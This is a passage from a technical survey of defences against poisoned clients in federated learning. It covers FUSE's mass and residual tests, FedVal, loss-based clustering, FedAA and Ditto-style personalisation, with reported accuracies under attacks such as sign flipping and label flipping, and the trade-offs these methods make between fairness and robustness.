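Like norm screening, the mass test can reject a disadvantaged client. At $q=1$, a regular client's mass equals its loss, so a client whose loss is more than 2.5 times the median fails the test even if its update fits the cone perfectly. In worked example A, ordinary clients have a loss of 0.4 and the disadvantaged client has a loss of 1.2, three times as much. FUSE would discard its update unless clients with larger masses had already used up the rejections. At $q=2$, a loss only 1.6 times the median is enough to fail.

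Sun and colleagues prove that FUSE rejects every attacker and no honest client under certain conditions. With a threshold of 2.5, every honest client's mass must lie within a factor of about 1.6 of the honest median. The server must also know the exact number of attackers, and each attacker must fail one of the tests by a clear enough margin.

Honest clients had similar losses in these experiments. At one checkpoint for each dataset, the client at the 90th percentile had a loss only 6% to 28% above the median. The "high-loss" clients are the fifth with the highest losses in each round, so most of them were only mildly disadvantaged. The results below do not show what happens to a client with three times the usual loss.

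The largest trusted class loss could serve as a different threshold. A regular client's loss is an average of the class losses, so it cannot exceed the largest, which is 2.0 in the example with cats, dogs and frogs. If clients reported their losses, a server could accept a loss of 1.2 and question one of 2.4. FUSE does not do this, and the check would fail for a client whose frogs are harder to classify than the server's. Under FUSE's own assumption, though, it would separate the disadvantaged client from the poisoned pair in example A.

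### Results against seven attacks

The tests of FUSE had the same set-up as the audit of norm screening described earlier, with ten honest clients in each round and four attackers in the attacked runs. The datasets were CIFAR-10, MNIST, AG News and EMNIST, which contains handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes. The server was given the correct number of attackers. Each result in the table is an average over up to five random seeds.

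Of the seven attacks, sign flipping reverses the average honest update, and inner-product manipulation also triples its length. A third sends random noise, and a fourth sends the highest-loss honest client's update multiplied by five. ALIE is the small-shift attack described earlier. Min-Max and Min-Sum push an update as far as they can in a harmful direction while keeping it about as close to the honest updates as those are to one another.

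For each seed, Sun and colleagues used the attack that most damaged each method. On each measure, the table compares FUSE with the best of seven other methods. The last column gives accuracy on the worst-served tenth of clients, also under the most damaging attack.

| Dataset | No attack: FUSE / best rival | Worst attack: FUSE / best rival | Worst-served tenth: FUSE / best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
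| CIFAR-10 | 82.3% / 81.9% | 73.9% / 43.8% | 63.6% / 30.5% |
| MNIST | 93.8% / 96.4% | 92.4% / 88.5% | 87.1% / 79.6% |
| EMNIST | 79.1% / 80.3% | 78.3% / 61.2% | 70.0% / 50.2% |
| AG News | 82.3% / 83.9% | 77.8% / 64.4% | 63.8% / 48.2% |

FUSE's lead under the worst attack ranges from 3.9 points on MNIST to 30.1 on CIFAR-10. On the image datasets, the strongest competing method was FLTrust, which also uses trusted data and weights each client by how closely the direction of its update matches that of an update computed from those data. FUSE outperformed FLTrust on all five seeds of each image dataset. On AG News, one of FUSE's five seeds did not complete every attack. Without an attack, FUSE was slightly less accurate than the best competing method on three of the four datasets.

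FUSE also mostly rejected the right clients. Over the first 300 rounds, it removed 85.7% to 99.8% of the attackers' updates, depending on the dataset, and 0% to 9.7% of the updates from the highest-loss fifth of honest clients. Norm screening removed 22% to 36% of the updates from those honest clients. The exception was the ALIE attack on AG News, where FUSE caught no attackers in those rounds and rejected 68% of the high-loss honest clients' updates.

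Results from the first 300 rounds may be too favourable, because honest clients' losses are still similar early in training. Over all 1,000 rounds on MNIST, with a single seed, FUSE caught 88% of the attackers and rejected 5% of all honest updates.

Removing one component at a time confirms what each does. On CIFAR-10, again for a single seed, accuracy under the attack that multiplies an honest update fell from 79.0% to 52.4% without the mass test. Under Min-Max, it fell from 79.3% to 36.7% without the residual test. The step-size correction raised accuracy under the worst attack from 70.1% to 77.5% on CIFAR-10 but made no real difference on MNIST.

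Another comparison isolates the effect of letting the mass vary. BOBA, an earlier method, also describes updates as mixtures of classes but assumes that the coefficients add up to 1. When Sun and colleagues built that assumption into FUSE's residual test on MNIST, the test caught only 56% of the Min-Max attackers instead of nearly all. Most regular clients also violated the assumption, because their masses were 0.2 to 0.3. Against sign flipping, however, the BOBA assumption worked better, catching 92% of attackers compared with 58% for the cone.

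### The cost of expecting attackers who are not there

FUSE always rejects as many updates as the assumed number of attackers. If that number is four and there are no attackers, it discards four of the ten honest updates each round. The harm is barely visible in accuracy, which on MNIST was 93.8% with or without these unnecessary rejections.

The loss weights show more clearly that overestimating the number of attackers hurts honest clients with high losses. With four attackers expected and four present, the highest-loss fifth of honest clients on MNIST kept at least 84% of their total loss weight after screening, whichever attack was used. With four expected and none present, they kept 61%. Underestimating the number also does harm. When FUSE was set to expect two attackers and there were four, its worst-attack accuracy on MNIST fell from 92.4% to 81.9%.

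With a threshold that adapts to the spread of the scores, the server would not have to reject a fixed number of updates. In a test of one such threshold, the share of honest updates rejected when there was no attack fell from 40% to 3–6%, but the share of attackers caught during an attack also fell, from 88–97% to 71–79%. This tradeoff might be reasonable where attacks are rare, especially if the main aim is fairness.

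### What FUSE would do with wrong labels

None of the seven attacks changes labels, so the experiments do not show how well FUSE separates a disadvantaged client from a poisoned one. A small calculation, not from the paper, suggests that this depends on how many labels are wrong.

Take a two-class task in which the model gives the true class a probability of $p$ on every cat. Suppose someone flips the labels on a random fraction $\rho$ of a client's cats. The output error formula given earlier shows that this multiplies the client's coefficient for cats by

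$$1-\frac{\rho}{1-p}.$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and 5% of the labels are wrong, the coefficient is halved. The update still lies inside the cone and looks like that of a regular client with fewer cats, so the residual test cannot detect the wrong labels. At 10% the coefficient is zero, and above 10% it is negative, which a regular client cannot produce. If every label is wrong, it is −9 times its value with correct labels. As the model improves, $1-p$ shrinks, so FUSE should become more sensitive to wrong labels.

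An update with a negative coefficient can still escape detection. An update that pushes cats away from the label "cat" may resemble one that pushes frogs towards "frog", and a non-negative mixture can then fit it fairly well. In the experiments, the attacks closest to a poisoned client are the two that reverse the honest average. On MNIST, FUSE detected only 58% and 59% of those updates over a full run and rejected about 16% of the honest ones, but accuracy fell by less than two points. A poisoned client reverses its own classes rather than the average of everyone's, so it might be easier or harder to detect.

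### Attacks that look like regular clients

An attacker with full control over its update can choose a plausible mass and a non-negative mixture of classes, which gives FUSE no basis for rejecting the update, however harmful the mixture is. Sun and colleagues built attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10. Between rounds 200 and 299, four versions reduced accuracy to between 13% and 21%, compared with 54% without an attack. They ran one version to the end, and accuracy recovered to 65.6%, compared with 82.4% without an attack.

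Because FUSE tests only the last layer, an attacker can also pass by sending a normal last layer and reversing and enlarging all the earlier ones. This attack made training collapse on all three image datasets. A poisoned client follows the protocol, so it cannot use either attack, but both show that a dishonest client can pass FUSE's tests.

The assumption about classes seems to matter less in practice than in theory, at least for moderate differences in image quality. In experiments on CIFAR-10, clients held rotated, recoloured or corrupted pictures while the trusted set stayed unaltered. Over 300 rounds, accuracy under the worst attack stayed within one point of the accuracy without an attack, and high-loss honest clients kept over 98% of their loss weight. The labels were still correct, so these results don't cover the Londoner's case.

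The trusted labels also have to be correct, but their number mattered less. On MNIST, accuracy under the worst attack was 90.3% with one trusted example per class, 92.4% with 20 and 92.8% with 50. The extra computation took the server about 1.4 seconds per round, compared with three milliseconds for norm screening.

### Judging clients by their results on the server's data

FUSE uses trusted data to work out what a regular update should look like. In other methods, the server tests each client's trained model on the trusted data, using the server's own labels. This loss differs from the one in q-FFL, which comes from testing the server's model on the client's labels.

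A poisoned client tends to have a large loss on both tests. A disadvantaged client also has a large loss on the first test, but on the second it may do better than any other client on the kinds of example that only it holds. Whether that helps the client depends on how the server scores the second test.

An early version of the idea rejected the clients with the largest overall loss on the server's data. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, replaced rejection with a score for each class. Let $L_{k,i}$ be the loss of client $i$'s model on trusted examples of class $k$, and $\bar L_k$ the average of that loss over clients. The client's score is

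$$S_i=\sum_k\left[\max\left(1,\left(\frac{\bar L_k}{\bar L}\right)^{s_2}\right)\frac{s_1(\bar L_k-L_{k,i})}{M_k}+C s_1\right],$$

where $\bar L$ is the average loss over all classes and $M_k$ measures the spread of the losses on class $k$. The constant $C$ gives an average client a baseline score. Each client's share of the weight is its score divided by the sum of the scores.

A large loss on the server's data therefore lowers a client's weight, whereas a large local loss raises it in q-FFL. But the first factor makes a class count for more when most clients do badly on it. If the average loss is 3.0 on frogs and 1.5 over all classes, then at $s_2=3$ an advantage on frogs counts eight times as much as it otherwise would. A client with frog data that others lack can gain weight even if its model is mediocre on the other classes. In each round the server tries several values of $s_2$ and keeps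 the one that gives the lowest loss on its own data.

In one test on CIFAR-10, 70% of the clients had no examples of two of the ten classes. With plain averaging, accuracy on those classes stayed close to zero, while FedVal learned them. On handwriting data, FedVal raised accuracy on lower-case letters, the least common group, from 32% to 53%. It also gave almost complete protection when a tenth or a fifth of clients relabelled their horse images as deer. Between seven and eight trusted examples per class were enough for that protection.

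These results concern fairness between classes rather than clients. A rare class gains weight because the server has examples of it and counts it separately. A rare breed within the class "dog" gains no weight unless the server's trusted examples of dogs include it, and even then the other dogs dilute its effect on the score. The score can include other groups, but only if someone knows which ones to add and has labelled examples of them.

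The averages in the score can also be manipulated. One client could send a model with an enormous loss on frogs, which would raise $\bar L_k$ and make every other client look good on that class. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the server would need to impose one even for classification. Valadi and colleagues suggest this remedy for other kinds of task, but they argue that the manipulation hardly matters for classification because classification losses are limited.

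### Dropping the clients with the worst results

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses a single score per client, the loss of the client's model on all the server's trusted data. The server divides these losses into a low group and a high group with a standard clustering method. It then averages the models in the low group and gives the others zero weight.

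The method does not require the number of attackers as an input, and it can work with only one honest client. If the server kept only the model with the lowest trusted loss, that loss would be no higher than the average trusted loss of the honest models, whatever the attackers sent. If every model's trusted loss is within $\delta$ of its true loss, the chosen model's true loss is at most $2\delta$ above the honest average.

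In the label-flipping experiments, ten clients had equal random shares of the data, and five of them applied the pairwise flip from round 15 of 50. The table shows average accuracy after the attack began.

| Dataset | Loss-based clustering | Plain mean | Median | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 31.8% | 33.2% | 65.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 43.1% |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 36.7% | 41.3% | 49.8% |

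Loss-based clustering scored at most about two points lower than training without an attack. Multi-Krum did just as well on CIFAR-10 but failed on the other two datasets, where the poisoned updates could be more alike than the honest ones. When there are as many poisoned clients as honest ones, the plain mean and the median cannot identify the correct labels, but trusted labels can.

The server had far more trusted data here than in FUSE, about 5,000 pictures for CIFAR-10. More importantly, every honest client had the same kind of data. The clustering step always splits the clients into two groups, even if nobody is attacking. This does little harm when the clients are similar, since the models it drops are almost the same as those it keeps. But if the clients had different kinds of data, the high-loss group would tend to contain those with unusual data. For example, a client with only frog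 pictures may train a model that labels everything a frog, which does badly on the server's other nine classes. Kritharakis and colleagues leave clients with different kinds of data to future work.

### Learning the weights from a reward

A server can also learn which weights give a good model. He, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *FedAA*, do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward:

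1. The server measures the distance between every pair of client models and keeps a fixed percentage of clients, those with the smallest total distance to all the others.
2. A small neural network takes these total distances as its input and outputs one weight per remaining client.
3. The server averages the models with these weights and tests the result on a trusted set with equal numbers of each class. For MNIST this has 100 pictures of each digit.
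4. The accuracy on that set is the reward, which the server uses to improve the network that chooses the weights.

Neither kind of loss enters a client's weight directly. A client with a rare class should gain weight if including that client raises accuracy on the balanced trusted set, and He and colleagues regard this as the source of the method's fairness. That fairness therefore depends on what the trusted set contains. If it contained mostly zeros and ones, the server would learn to favour clients with those digits.

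The first step may discard a client with unusual data before the server uses the trusted data, because that client's model tends to be far from the others. Keeping a larger percentage of clients protects such a client but lets in more attackers. The weighting network also receives only distances, so it cannot directly distinguish a model that is far away because of rare classes from one that is far away because of wrong labels.

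He and colleagues tested FedAA against three attacks, all of which alter the transmitted model rather than the labels. In the later comparison by Sun and colleagues, two of whom also worked on FedAA, it had the highest accuracy on MNIST without an attack, at 96.4%, but fell to 43.0% under the worst of the seven attacks. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 75.1% to 22.2%, although its reward measured exactly this loss of accuracy.

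## Giving each client its own model

The server has to tell disadvantaged clients from poisoned ones only because all clients share one model. The Londoner's phone and the poisoned phone both label fried potatoes "chips". If each phone has its own model, the Londoner's can learn "chips" while most American phones keep "fries". The poisoned phone's model will also learn "chips", but only its owner gets the wrong name, so the server doesn't need to tell the two phones apart.

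Training a separate model for each client, known as personalisation, eases the conflict between fairness and robustness. A client with a large loss can be served well by changing its own model, so it doesn't need extra weight in the shared one. Because the shared model no longer has to suit every client, the server can train it for robustness and let clients adapt it to their own data.

### How Ditto trains two kinds of model

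In Ditto, the method of Li and colleagues, client $i$ trains a model $v_i$ to minimise

$$f_i(v_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_i-w^*\rVert^2,$$

where $w^*$ is the shared model. The first term fits the client's own data, and the second penalises distance from the shared model. The setting $\lambda$ is a single number, unrelated to the weights in AFL. At $\lambda=0$ each client trains alone, and as $\lambda$ goes to infinity every client's model approaches the shared one.

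Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current shared model $w^t$ to a random selection of clients.
2. Each client trains a copy of $w^t$ on its own data, as in FedAvg.
3. The client also takes several steps on its own model, $v_i\leftarrow v_i-\eta\,[\nabla f_i(v_i)+\lambda(v_i-w^t)]$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. The client sends back only the change in the copy, and the server averages these changes to update the shared model.

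Each client's own model never leaves its device and has no effect on the shared model. A poisoned client can therefore harm others only through its update to $w^t$, and under plain averaging a large loss does not increase that update's weight.

The value of $\lambda$ determines how much of this harm reaches a regular client. Suppose the client's loss is half the squared distance from $u_i$, the best model for its own data. Its model is then

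$$v_i=\frac{u_i+\lambda w^*}{1+\lambda}.$$

If attackers shift $w^*$, the client's model shifts by a fraction $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of that distance, which is 9% at $\lambda=0.1$ and half at $\lambda=1$.

A simpler alternative is to finish training the shared model first and then let each client fine-tune it. For strongly convex losses, both procedures reach the same solution. With neural networks, Li and colleagues found that training the shared and client models together worked better under a strong attack. They suggest that the shared model is less corrupted early in training, so the clients' own models can learn from it before it becomes more corrupted.

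### The best λ in a simple case

Li and colleagues work out the best $\lambda$ for a task in which each client estimates a single number. The regular clients' true values vary around a common centre with variance $\tau^2$. Each client has $m$ observations of its own value, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Of the $n$ clients, $a$ are malicious, and their values vary around the same centre with a larger variance, $\tau_a^2$. The shared model is the average of all $n$ estimates. The best setting for a regular client is

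$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\cdot\frac{n}{n\tau^2+\frac{a}{n-1}(\tau_a^2-\tau^2)}.$$

Without attackers, this is $\sigma^2/(m\tau^2)$. Clients should rely less on the shared model when they have more data, differ more from one another, or face more or stronger attackers.

The table applies the formula to ten clients with $\sigma^2/m=1$ and, where there is an attack, two malicious clients with $\tau_a^2=10$. Each error is the expected squared error for a regular client. A client that trains alone has an error of 1 in every row.

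| Regular clients | Attackers | Best $\lambda$ | Error with Ditto | Error with shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar ($\tau^2=0.01$) | None | 100 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Similar ($\tau^2=0.01$) | Two | 4.3 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Different ($\tau^2=1$) | None | 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Different ($\tau^2=1$) | Two | 0.83 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Attackers change the best $\lambda$ a lot when regular clients are similar, but only slightly when those clients already differ. Ditto also improves most on the shared model when clients differ.

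In this model, the same $\lambda^*$ minimises both the average error and the variance of the errors across regular clients, so it is the best choice for both robustness and fairness. Any other value adds error to each client's estimate, which raises both the average and the variance. Even at $\lambda^*$, both rise with the number and strength of the attackers.

The result depends on some favourable assumptions. All regular clients have the same number of observations and values from the same distribution, so no minority in the theory is disadvantaged from the start. The attackers' errors are independent and partly cancel out, whereas clients with the same pairwise flips all push the model in the same direction. The claim of optimality under attack covers only methods that use the client's own estimate and the average of the other clients' estimates. A server that examined each estimate separately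 might do better. Li and colleagues extend the theory to a restricted form of linear regression, but not to neural networks.

### Ditto's results in 2021

The table shows average accuracy (%) on regular devices in the label-poisoning experiments described earlier. Each cell gives the result for Ditto, for devices that train alone, and for a shared model trained by plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | 20% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 80% poisoned |
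|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3 / 87.6 / 91.1 | 94.4 / 87.4 / 89.7 | 93.7 / 87.6 / 85.5 | 90.7 / 87.9 / 75.3 |
| FEMNIST | 83.4 / 62.8 / 80.4 | 80.2 / 62.0 / 77.3 | 76.2 / 62.7 / 72.7 | 67.2 / 60.7 / 57.4 |
| CelebA | 91.1 / 69.2 / 91.1 | 82.0 / 69.0 / 81.0 | 71.4 / 68.2 / 53.5 | 72.4 / 68.1 / 22.8 |
| Vehicle | 87.2 / 83.6 / 86.6 | 85.7 / 83.5 / 84.7 | 82.7 / 84.0 / 64.3 | 83.4 / 85.7 / 26.0 |
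| StackOverflow | 31.7 / 31.1 / 15.5 | 32.3 / 31.1 / 15.3 | 31.4 / 31.3 / 15.6 | 35.9 / 31.9 / 16.9 |

Ditto is at least as accurate as the shared model in every cell. With a fifth of devices poisoned, it also beats TERM by about 10 to 19 points on the first four datasets. At that poisoning level, its accuracy is slightly more uniform than the shared model's on Fashion-MNIST, FEMNIST and Vehicle. On CelebA it is less uniform, with a standard deviation of 26 points compared with the shared model's 22.

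Much of Ditto's lead over the shared model at 20% poisoning has little to do with the attack. On FEMNIST, the lead is 2.9 points with the attack and 3.0 without it. On Fashion-MNIST, each device has only five of the ten classes, so its own model has an easier task than the shared model. Resistance to poisoning matters more when half or more of the devices are poisoned. At those levels, Ditto is often only a few points better than having each device train alone, and on Vehicle it is slightly worse.

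The same pattern held under stronger attacks. When a fifth of the devices used model replacement on Fashion-MNIST, Ditto reached 90.2%, compared with 55.1% for the shared model and 87.4% for devices training alone. When half of the devices attacked, the shared model fell to 27.5%, while Ditto reached 87.3% and training alone reached 87.6%. On FEMNIST, with a fifth of the devices attacking, Ditto reached 61.3%, just below the 62.0% for training alone.

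Because Ditto works with any shared model, Li and colleagues also combined it with robust aggregation, including clipping. When 10% of FEMNIST devices attacked by model replacement, accuracy was 79.5% with clipping alone, 69.1% with Ditto alone and 81.3% with both. When 15% attacked, accuracy was 6.0% with clipping alone and 70.7% with both. But when 80% of FEMNIST devices had poisoned labels, adding clipping lowered Ditto's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.5%. These Ditto figures use the best fixed $\lambda$ for regular devices, which the operator of a real network would not know.

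Other forms of personalisation can help too. With half of the CelebA devices poisoned, fine-tuning the finished shared model matched Ditto at 72.1%, and Per-FedAvg, which trains a starting point that clients can adapt quickly, reached 75.6%. But on FEMNIST, Per-FedAvg reached only 60.4%, while Ditto with the best fixed $\lambda$ reached 76.7%.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

*FedTilt* (Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang, 2025) proposes a rival method that adds tilted losses to Ditto's objective so that clients can give less weight to outliers in their own data. The paper also retests Ditto using Ditto's original code. In each round, 30% of the training images had 30% of their pixels corrupted. The table gives average accuracy.

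| Dataset | FedAvg, clean | Ditto, clean | FedAvg, corrupted | Ditto, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 99.3% | 95.6% | 99.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.7% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 74.2% | 81.7% | 52.7% |

These results don't contradict the 2021 results on label poisoning, because they involved only correct labels. They do show a different weakness in Ditto, which protects a regular client by letting it rely on its own data. This helps less if those data are corrupted.

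That cannot explain why Ditto was eight points behind FedAvg on clean CIFAR-10, since a large $\lambda$ should bring its accuracy close to FedAvg's. Zhang and colleagues say they tuned Ditto's settings for the best performance. They also report that Ditto's loss was still unstable after 10,000 rounds when they added random noise to the images, so training difficulty may be part of the reason. FedAvg's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was two points higher with corrupted images than with clean ones. Small differences in this test therefore mean little, but Ditto's fall to 34.8% is far too large to dismiss on those grounds.

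*Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) tests a version of Ditto that adds random noise to protect clients' privacy. The noise makes the shared model less reliable, much as attackers do. The chosen $\lambda$ was 0.01 with weak privacy protection and 0.005 with stronger, which fits the theory that clients should rely less on a worse shared model. This version was more accurate and fairer than four other personalised methods with privacy noise, but the comparison included no attackers.

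Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared FairMean only with methods that train a single shared model, so their results don't show whether a disadvantaged client does better with a capped weight or with its own model.

### Clients with little data

A client with few examples needs the shared model most, so it is also the most exposed to attacks on that model. Suppose $\sigma^2/\tau^2=10$ in the estimation task. If clients have 10 examples each, the best $\lambda$ without attackers is 1, and half of any error in the shared model reaches the client. If they have 1,000 each, the best $\lambda$ is 0.01, and 1% of the error does. Training alone may not be a good alternative, since FEMNIST devices that did so lost almost 18 points of accuracy compared with the unpoisoned shared model.

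Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, study this trade-off when attackers are Byzantine. Each client minimises a mixture of its own loss and the average loss of the regular clients, with a share $c$ on the average. Here $c=0$ means training alone and $c=1$ full collaboration. For two-class tasks, if one leaves out constants and logarithms, the best share is approximately

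$$c^*\approx\frac{\sqrt{D/m}-\Phi}{(b/n)\,G^2},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. $D$ measures the complexity of the model, $\Phi$ how far the client's data differ from the average, $b/n$ the fraction of attackers, and $G^2$ the spread of the regular gradients. A client should train alone if $\Phi$ exceeds $\sqrt{D/m}$, because other clients' data then mislead it more than they help. Otherwise, a larger fraction of attackers reduces how much it should collaborate.

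Allouah and colleagues' experiments used robust aggregation against sign-flipping attacks. In a simulated estimation task with 150 attackers among 600 clients, the right amount of collaboration halved the error compared with training alone. On MNIST with 20 clients, little data and three or six attackers, partial collaboration was more accurate than training alone or full collaboration. With nine attackers, full collaboration gave less than 50% accuracy. They note that their algorithm needs a lot of communication, since each client in effect runs its own federated training.

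Robust aggregation can therefore protect clients with little data, but it may also discard updates from those among them whose data are unusual. The shared model then learns little about data like theirs, and they have too few examples to correct it themselves. For these clients, personalisation doesn't resolve the conflict between fairness and robustness.

### New clients

Ditto's joint training requires each device to keep its own model between rounds. A phone that has just joined has no such model, but it can fine-tune the finished shared model instead. With a fifth of FEMNIST devices poisoned, fine-tuning gave 77.8% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for Ditto with the best fixed $\lambda$. The accuracy gap can be much larger under stronger attacks. On the version of FEMNIST with five classes per device, fine-tuning reached 78.8% and Ditto 93.6% when a tenth of devices used model replacement.

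A new client with no labelled examples cannot fine-tune the shared model, so it has to use that model as it is, with any damage from poisoning.

### Choosing λ without knowing who is malicious

The formula for the best $\lambda$ requires the number and strength of the attackers, which clients don't know. Choosing the wrong value can greatly reduce accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST with a fifth of devices poisoned, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 2 increased accuracy from 92.0% to 94.2%. When half of the devices used model replacement, the same change reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 60.6%.

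Li and colleagues let each device try three values of $\lambda$ and keep the one that works best on its own validation data, which it sets aside from training. A regular device has correct labels for this test, and a malicious device's choice doesn't affect the shared model. Under label poisoning, accuracy was at most 1.8 points lower than with the best fixed $\lambda$, which was chosen knowing which devices were regular. The largest drop under any attack was 4.3 points.

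Li and colleagues assumed that each device had information about whether the attack was strong, which a real device might lack. They gave devices smaller values of $\lambda$ to try under strong attacks. Devices with fewer than four validation examples instead used a fixed value of 0.1 or 1, depending on the same information.

Choosing $\lambda$ locally also fails a client whose labels are wrong by accident. A hospital that has swapped two diagnostic codes has the same mistake in its validation data, so it will tend to choose a $\lambda$ that lets its model reproduce the mistake. Personalisation reduces the harm to other hospitals, but it may leave this hospital with a worse model than the shared one.

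### When everyone needs the same model

Some uses require a single model. A group of hospitals may want to publish one diagnostic tool, or a company may want to sell a model to people who took no part in training. Mohri and colleagues designed AFL for the latter case.

Ditto also produces a shared model, but its fairness comes from the clients' own models. The shared model's fairness and robustness depend on how it was trained, so whoever publishes it still has to choose between plain averaging, capped weights and screening.
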